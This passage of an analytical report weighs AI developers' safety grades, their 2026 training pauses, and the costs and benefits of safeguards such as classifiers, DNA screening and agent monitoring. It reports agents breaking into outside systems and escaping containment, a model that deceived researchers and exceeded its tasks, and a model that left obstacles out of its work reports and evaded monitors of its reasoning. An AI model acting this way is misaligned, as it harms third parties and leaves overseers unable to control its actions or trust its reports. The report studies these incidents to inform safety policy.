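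| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F |

The grades partly measure openness, since information sharing is one of the six areas and reviewers can give little credit for work they can't see. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and all three companies with failing grades were among them. Mistral, a French company that publishes open weights, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its way of developing models. The complaint is partly fair, because a company can't monitor models that run on other people's computers, but it can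 still test a model before publishing the weights.

The grades also depend on the reviewers' opinions. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the reviewers agreed. The index also covers subjects such as military contracts that have little to do with the safeguards discussed here. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Within weeks of the index's publication, the two top-ranked companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, though these companies also run some of the most capable agents, and Anthropic found its cases by looking for them.

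Small differences in score therefore mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is too large to dismiss. The institute also lists improvements that it thinks would take "relatively modest effort". Google DeepMind could make clear which internal body can stop a release without the approval of top executives. OpenAI could remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely. The last recommendation appeared four days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although the attack came from a test rather than ordinary internal use. Measures like these need hardly any computing or new research, but they would take away some of the executives' freedom to decide, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for not adopting them.

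The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do, as the theory of racing predicts. But safeguards do not necessarily weaken when pledges do. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training that summer, after weakening their promises to do so.

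### Chinese and open-weight developers

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the three Chinese companies in the index, have no published safety framework. The reviewers thought the three companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and criticized the strategy of leaving the most severe risks to government guidance. They found that Z.ai builds some safety research into its products and has procedures for responding to incidents, and that Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their developer's intentions.

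Refusal rates for hazardous biology requests vary even more than the grades. In Marshall and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly any. Refusal training costs little and is widely understood, so DeepSeek must know how to do better. It has less to gain from this training than Anthropic, because anyone who downloads its open weights can train the refusals away. But DeepSeek also runs its models as an online service, where refusals and filters would work. Its managers may think the answers add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere, or may see no commercial reason to withhold them. A published framework would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

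Claude and xAI's Grok are closer on biology than their developers' grades suggest. Later generations of both have tended to score lower than earlier ones on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. More capable models should know more biology, so the later ones are probably refusing more of the questions. The test doesn't measure how easily a jailbreak would get past those refusals. The reviewers' main complaints about xAI concern more expensive or restrictive measures. They found large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities, no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a failed test to the decision to release a model. That pattern fits weak incentives, since refusals also protect a company from bad publicity, while a rule that could block a release mostly protects other people.

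Honest disagreement about the risk is a more plausible explanation in Mistral's case. The reviewers say its leaders consistently play down the risk from frontier models, and a company that thinks the risk is small would spend little on preventing a catastrophe even if it had to pay for all the damage. That belief is also convenient for a company that sells such models. Mistral ranks last despite being subject to the EU's AI Act, which shows that a demanding law does not quickly produce good safety practices, or at least visible ones.

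### Costly restraint in 2026

Several developers also gave up things of value in 2026:

| When | Developer | What it gave up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's skill at finding software flaws |
| From April | Anthropic | Most new product features, while about 150 engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy | No break-in by its models that it knew of |
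| July and August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training on its latest models for release; its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra had Critical cyber skills |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests; higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| Disclosed in September | Meta | An earlier launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
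| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model's conduct in internal tests |

OpenAI describes its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models intended for release. On 18 August, a significant number of other jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI says the work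 caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

The September pause was broader and lasted 11 days. It began after a model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

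Those results are the best evidence for the ignorance explanation. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening the same research environments in August, at considerable cost, and its agents could still escape them. With more money, OpenAI might have found the flaws sooner, but it evidently did not know how to build a secure environment on the first attempt.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had expected the model to be a major improvement in handling tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Customers would have noticed that behaviour too, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A developer would not have the same reason to delay a model whose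 only problem was that it gave a virologist too much help.

Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's report on the company's prospectus. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned a delay at his own company while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

No government ordered these pauses, but OpenAI's first one may not have been entirely voluntary. Its Preparedness Framework calls for halting development of a model with Critical capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. NDTV reports that the US government did impose a restriction on Anthropic, blocking the release of Mythos to foreigners in June and lifting the ban on 30 June.

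OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days. That is a real sacrifice if the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, although some work continued during the pauses, which made the sacrifice smaller. The strict version of the racing argument, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do, is therefore wrong. Companies can give up weeks, but nobody has yet shown that one would give up a year.

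### Why restraint followed incidents

Developers showed restraint mostly after something had gone wrong. The clearest exceptions are Anthropic's decisions in April, when it knew of no break-in by its models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests rather than an outside attack, but the company had already had two serious incidents by then.

An incident can make a company much more willing to spend on safeguards, as OpenAI's monitoring shows. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools. Within weeks of the attack, it required this monitoring for all its more capable models, even though it takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's earlier monitoring was inadequate by the standard it adopted in August. The danger had existed before the attack, and the company already had much of the technology.

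Still, that does not prove that OpenAI had knowingly accepted the risk. The attack was new information, because nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in a break-in before. Trout also expects "availability bias" in the AI industry, a tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which would lead a company to spend too little on safeguards before its first accident and perhaps too much just after it. The incentive explanation fits the timing too, since an accident brings reporters, investigators and worried customers, who give the company more reason to be careful.

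Whatever the cause, developers could learn from these incidents because nobody died in them. They may get no such warning before an epidemic.

### After the pauses

If restraint came from a lasting change of view, it should continue once public attention moves on. The evidence since October is mixed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, having barred its most advanced models in training from the internet. OpenAI has therefore kept at least one safeguard that makes its research less convenient.

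OpenAI also kept selling models with Critical cyber capabilities, at lower prices. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra to paying subscribers and outside developers, with the protections built for Astra. The model costs half as much as its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), and OpenAI suggests using it to process invoices. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level. The release is defensible if the protections hold, but wider use means more attempts to get around them.

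On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it held back GPT-6.1 over concerns about whether the model stayed within its authorization and how it reported its work to users. The safety report for GPT-6.2 is not very reassuring on these points. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

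The comparison is with a model already on sale, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than the version OpenAI shelved. But it suggests the delay did not produce a model that behaved clearly better than the one customers already had. If monitors get less information from each model's reasoning, the same spending on monitoring will also provide less protection.

Anthropic's commitments are also limited. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will still slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it could lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to speed up the development of later AI systems. That business plan gives even a careful company a strong reason not to slow down.

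### A dispute over readable reasoning

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been arguing for designs that keep a model's reasoning readable. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) describes a recent change that lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before writing each piece of their reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it also makes their written reasoning sparser, and that reasoning may reveal less about what a model is doing.

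ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints OpenAI's full statement, which says that the three fired employees had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. Korbak says the only reason he heard for his firing was the way he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of his job. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but whatever the reason, the firings may make other employees hesitate to raise concerns.

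A developer that adopts a more capable design whose reasoning is harder to read gets the commercial benefit, while the public shares the risk of weaker oversight. OpenAI says that keeping models' reasoning readable requires a commitment from the whole industry, as one would expect from a company in a race. But its managers could reasonably believe that other safeguards will make up for the lost readability. For instance, its new monitoring begins with detectors that read a model's internal activations instead of its written reasoning.

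Independent experts could help judge whether that belief is justified if they could examine the designs. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and METR said the company redacted some of the findings it could share.

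## Comparing costs with the risk removed

Whether society should want a safeguard depends on how much expected harm it removes and how much it burdens everyone, including scientists whose work it blocks and customers who wait longer for a product. A developer's reasons for adopting or rejecting the safeguard are not enough to decide this.

### The test for a single safeguard

A safeguard pays for itself when

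(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C* + *L* + *D*

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the annual probabilities of a catastrophe without and with the safeguard, and *H* is the harm it would cause, in dollars. *C* is the yearly cost of running the safeguard, *L* is the value of the legitimate use it blocks, and *D* is the loss to people who have to wait longer for useful products.

If an epidemic would do $22 trillion of harm, as in Righetti's main scenario, a safeguard that costs society $1 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of that epidemic by only about 1 in 22,000. At FEMA's value per life, that means preventing about 114 expected deaths a year.

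Running costs may be a small part of the total. Suppose a filter uses $300 million of computing a year, blocks research worth $2 billion and causes delays that cost users $1 billion. Its full cost is $3.3 billion, so it has to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 6,600 to be worthwhile. A developer that counted only the computing would require a reduction one-eleventh as large. It would also understate the benefit by counting only its own possible loss, which is much smaller than *H*.

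The same test applies to AI agents. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $200 billion, monitoring that costs $1 billion a year would have to lower the annual probability of that damage by half a percentage point to break even. That is about a hundred times the reduction needed in the epidemic example, because the harm is about a hundred times smaller.

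Some safeguards reduce the harm instead of the probability. If the annual chance of the epidemic is 1 percent, a stockpile of masks that would prevent a tenth of the deaths is worth about $22 billion a year.

### What forecasters expect from safeguards

The fall in probability is the hardest number to find. The most direct estimates come from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios where AI acquired certain abilities, and how they would change if certain safeguards were in place.

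Fifty-nine percent of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had a doctorate. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Workshop attendees may worry about the subject more than other biologists do, although the general forecasters gave similar answers about how AI would change the risk.

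The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

Taken literally, those answers put the risk at about 1.5 percent once o3 passed the test. But in Parry and colleagues' first survey, later that year, the median estimate for a similar outbreak was still 0.3 percent. Some forecasters may have assumed that safeguards would work. Others may have found a high score on a written test less alarming after a model achieved one and no attack followed.

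To study safeguards, the institute asked participants to assume that AI had enabled either 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the 50 percent case, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. Participants then considered a package of two measures:

- Frontier models would have to keep their weights private and have protection against jailbreaks.
- Major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers.

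With both in place, the median expert's estimate fell to 0.4 percent. The package removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89 percent. It also brought the risk close to the baseline in the 10 percent case.

These are forecasts, and nobody has tried the package. It also goes well beyond what developers and governments do now, because it bans open weights for frontier models. The 89 percent figure does not estimate what better classifiers would achieve if attackers could still download an equally capable open model.

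The share may also overstate how much of AI's contribution the package would remove. Screening would make attacks harder for people who don't use AI, so it should reduce the 0.3 percent baseline as well. If it cut the baseline to 0.2 percent, the remaining 0.4 percent would include 0.2 percentage points from AI, and the package would have removed 79 percent of what AI added. The total reduction would be the same, so this matters more for judging safeguards on AI than for judging the package as a whole.

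### A worked comparison

Righetti's main scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. If the package removed 89 percent of that harm, it would be worth $89 billion a year. The table repeats the calculation with a tenth of that effect, and with the lower estimates from reviewers of his model.

| Expected deaths that AI adds per year | Harm per year | Value if the package removes 89% | Value if it removes 8.9% |
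|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (Righetti) | $100 billion | $89 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 6,000 (all 11 reviewers) | $53 billion | $47 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 2,000 (the six experts among them) | $18 billion | $16 billion | $1.6 billion |

Cost data are patchy but allow a rough total. Amodei's figure of 5 percent, applied to Anthropic's whole computing bill, gives at most about $900 million a year for its classifiers. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent as much, the three companies would spend about $2.7 billion a year. RAND Europe's figures imply that mandatory DNA screening would cost the EU about €0.9 billion a year, including delays to research. If the major economies together spent five times that, screening would cost about $5 billion a year. Together, the two measures would cost about $8 billion a year, not counting the scientific work that classifiers block or the loss of open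 frontier models.

At full effect, the package would be worth about eleven times its cost on Righetti's estimate and twice its cost on the experts' estimate. At a tenth of that effect, it would roughly break even on Righetti's estimate and cost more than it is worth on the other two.

The ban on open weights is the largest missing cost. Companies and hospitals use open models to keep confidential data on their own computers, and start-ups use them to avoid depending on a competitor. Safety researchers need them too, since most published work on filtering and unlearning requires access to the weights. There seems to be no reliable estimate of what a ban at the frontier would cost. On Righetti's estimate, the package could absorb a cost of up to $81 billion a year and still be worthwhile if it had its full effect, but at a tenth of that effect almost any cost would be too much. A weak package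 is therefore easier to justify without the ban, although it would probably also remove less risk.

All of these benefits depend on AI giving as much help as the scenario assumes. Active Site's trial found no clear evidence that mid-2025 models helped. If there is a one-in-five chance that current models would give the assumed help without safeguards, the first figure falls from $89 billion to $18 billion. The valuation is also debatable because it applies an American value per life to deaths worldwide, although poorer countries generally use lower values. It also leaves out illness and economic disruption, which would raise the estimates.

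### Where the two studies differ

The calculation takes the share of risk removed from one study and the size of the harm from another, and their scenarios don't match.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | More than 100,000 deaths | More than 10,000 deaths within three years |
| Who causes it | Any human cause | Individuals and groups of up to five |
| Help from AI | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | Share of science graduates who can do so rises from 1 to 11% |
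| Annual risk without new safeguards | Rises from 0.3 to 1.25% | Rises from 0.15 to 1.05% |

The increases in risk are almost equal, but the institute's experts assumed much more help from AI than Righetti did, so they evidently thought a given improvement in laboratory skill would matter less. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a similar answer, putting the risk at 1.3 percent if half of the novices in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks.

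It isn't clear which way the mismatch biases the 89 percent. A small improvement in skill would mostly produce weak attackers, whom a filter or a DNA supplier could stop fairly easily. But the institute's question also covers states and other well-resourced groups, and the package would do less against them. The studies also aren't independent, because Righetti used data from the institute's survey and his five superforecasters had all taken part in it.

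The benefit can also be estimated from the survey, without his probabilities. If the package lowers the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points and each epidemic kills only 100,000 people, the minimum that counts, the package is worth about $7.4 billion a year. If each kills 2.5 million, it is worth about $186 billion. The estimate therefore depends as much on the likely death toll as on how well the safeguards work.

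### Why more layers may add little

The value of a safeguard depends on which others are already in place and whether it fails independently of them. If three safeguards each stop 80 percent of attempts, 0.8 percent of attempts get through when the safeguards fail independently, and 20 percent get through when they all fail on the same attempts.

Real defences probably lie between these extremes. The middle column of the table assumes that one attempt in ten comes from a skilled group that can defeat every layer. It also assumes that the layers fail independently against everyone else, and that each layer on its own would still stop 80 percent of all attempts.

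| Layers in place | Attempts that get through if failures are independent | If one attempt in ten defeats every layer | If failures coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

Testing each layer on its own would give the same results in all three columns. With $100 billion of harm at stake, the third layer is worth $3.2 billion a year in the first column, about $1 billion in the second and nothing in the last. A developer that assumed the layers were independent could therefore pay more for a third layer than it is worth.

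Safeguards tend to fail together when they share a weak point. Someone who steals a model's weights escapes its filters, account checks and monitoring at once. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same unusual request. DNA screening is less likely to fail when a classifier does, because a different company runs it and examines a physical order, although a skilled attacker might get around both.

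The forecasters' estimate of 89 percent may be somewhat optimistic about this. If the two halves of the package failed independently, each would have to remove about two-thirds of the added risk for the package to remove 89 percent. But if both halves failed in the same cases, the whole package would remove only about two-thirds.

Safeguards can work especially well together when they act on different causes of the risk. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who attempt an attack to one per million alone leaves them below 33,000. Raising both leads to more than 100,000. Because the two factors multiply, halving both the success rate and the number of attempts would cut the risk from that group by three-quarters.

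### How much a whole society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the size of the danger instead of a list of safeguards. He asks what share of its income a society should spend to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. For comparison, he uses the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

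In his model, people choose between consuming more now and improving their chance of surviving a single future danger. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

The first factor, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second, *δ*, is the risk itself. The third, *v*, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180.

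Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible minimum for *η* and assumes a 1 percent risk over the next two decades. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent, so spending about 1.8 percent of GDP a year would be worthwhile. He places no value on future generations in this calculation.

His full model gives a much higher figure. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and half of it is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

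| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs. In 33.1 percent of runs, the best policy was to spend nothing.

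Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this test by multiplying three numbers: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the most people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate all the removable risk. If the product is below 1, society should spend nothing. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, but it would fall below 1 if spending were a fifth as effective or if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

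Righetti's scenario would fail this test. It adds 120,000 expected deaths in ten years, about 0.0015 percent of the world's population, while Jones's baseline is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Under Jones's assumption about how effective spending is, optimal spending in his model would be zero for a risk that small. But the package of classifiers and screening would cost a tiny fraction of annual American GDP, which is about $31 trillion. If the package works nearly as well as the forecasters expect, it is far more effective per dollar than Jones assumes. His model estimates how much people should be willing to pay, but engineers still have to find safeguards worth buying.

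Gilson (2026) reports that Jones thinks spending should be far higher than it is now, at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about 17 times Anthropic's annual spending on computing, at its rate in the first half of 2026. Filters and DNA screening could not use that much money, so most of it would have to go to research, defences outside the AI companies or slower development. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

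His argument doesn't depend on giving great weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They warn that an argument based mainly on the distant future could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

### When the benefits of AI justify the risk

A safeguard that delays useful AI may also lead to deaths. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a common assumption (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1 percent,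 because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a person's life.

Health gains raise the acceptable risk much more. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and in the model a year of life gained from medicine counts the same as one lost to extinction. Jones notes that many people consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, a view that implies a lower limit on acceptable risk.

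This affects *D*, the cost of delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI were about to halve that number, each day of delay would lead to about 80,000 deaths, more than Righetti's scenario adds in six years. Few safeguards would delay all medical progress, and nobody has shown that current models are close to such a breakthrough. The example is still a reason to avoid broad biology filters that slow medical research, and to offer vetted access to the scientists doing it.

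Even when large benefits justify accepting a risk, reducing it can still be worthwhile. The 2023 model compares adopting AI with doing without it, and leaves out the option of first spending money or time to make AI safer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds the option of a pause for safety work. It also considers the possibility of faster economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risk.

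### Whether small probabilities can support the sums

Critics may object that nobody can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk, so multiplying such an estimate by trillions of dollars only makes a guess look exact. The forecasts support this objection. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2050. Superforecasters put it at 1.5 percent and experts at 8 percent, though there were only 14 experts.

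Righetti acknowledges the problem. His reviewers' estimates were uncertain by factors of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. The forecasters he drew on split into two camps over whether any known virus design could start an epidemic, so an average would represent neither view. Even past attempts are hard to count. Public records suggest about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, while some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

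Forecasters have also been wrong in both directions, expecting AI to take years longer than it did to match the virologists and then greatly overestimating how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

Deciding whether to fund a safeguard takes less precision than forecasting the risk, however, because the benefit only has to exceed the cost across the plausible range. For an epidemic of Righetti's size, a safeguard that removed a tenth of the total risk would be worth about $110 million a year if the risk were 0.005 percent, and $22 billion if it were 1 percent. A $50 million measure would pay for itself at either level of risk. A $5 billion measure would pay for itself at the higher level, but nearly all the money would be wasted at the lower one. The objection is therefore strong against expensive measures that rely on a high estimate, including spending several percent of GDP, and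 weak against cheap ones.

Averaging the two estimates does not solve the problem, because nearly all of the average comes from the higher one. If both were equally likely to be right, the average risk would be about 0.5 percent. Someone could justify almost any expense by naming an even higher number. One defence is to treat small chances of benefit in the same way, such as the chance that a blocked research project would have produced the vaccine for the next pandemic. Another is to favour measures that also prevent common harms, such as faster software repair.

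Research that narrows the range is also valuable. After Active Site's trial, the median forecast fell enough to lower the expected harm from an epidemic of the size Righetti considers by about $22 billion a year. Repeating the trial with current models would probably cost far less than making the wrong decision about an expensive safeguard.

### The safeguards side by side

The costs below come from different years, countries and kinds of accounts, so they can't simply be added up. Only the biological route has risk estimates detailed enough for the full test. For the other routes, a developer can calculate how much a safeguard would have to achieve, as in the monitoring example, but has little evidence on whether it would do so.

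| Safeguard | Known cost | Who pays | Route covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | About 1% of training computing; some loss of useful biology | Developers; biologists | Biological misuse, including with open weights | Cheap further training restores the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Low, but no separate figure | Developers; users with legitimate requests | Biological and cyber misuse | Jailbreaks; users of open weights can remove it |
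| Classifiers | About 1 to 5% of the computing used to answer requests; blocked research | Developers; scientists | Mainly biological misuse of hosted models | Attackers switch to unguarded models |
| Vetted access | Identity checks; exclusion of some honest users | Developers; users | Biological and cyber misuse | Stolen accounts; qualified people with bad intentions |
| Security of model weights | Slower research; no published figure | Developers | Misuse of stolen models, mainly by states and organized groups | Open models catch up within months |
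| Containment and monitoring of agents | Roughly 20% of the computing monitored; pauses in research | Developers | Unauthorized action by agents | Unknown software flaws; harder-to-read reasoning |
| DNA synthesis screening | About €0.9 billion a year for an EU mandate | DNA suppliers; research organizations | Biological misuse with any model | Suppliers that don't screen; redesigned sequences |
| Outbreak detection and response | About £1 billion for the UK's preparedness strategy | Taxpayers | Biological attacks and natural epidemics | Slow to build; acts only after a release |
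| Faster software repair | £130 million in recent UK commitments; work to install fixes | Taxpayers; software operators | Cyberattacks by people or agents | Many small organizations install fixes late |
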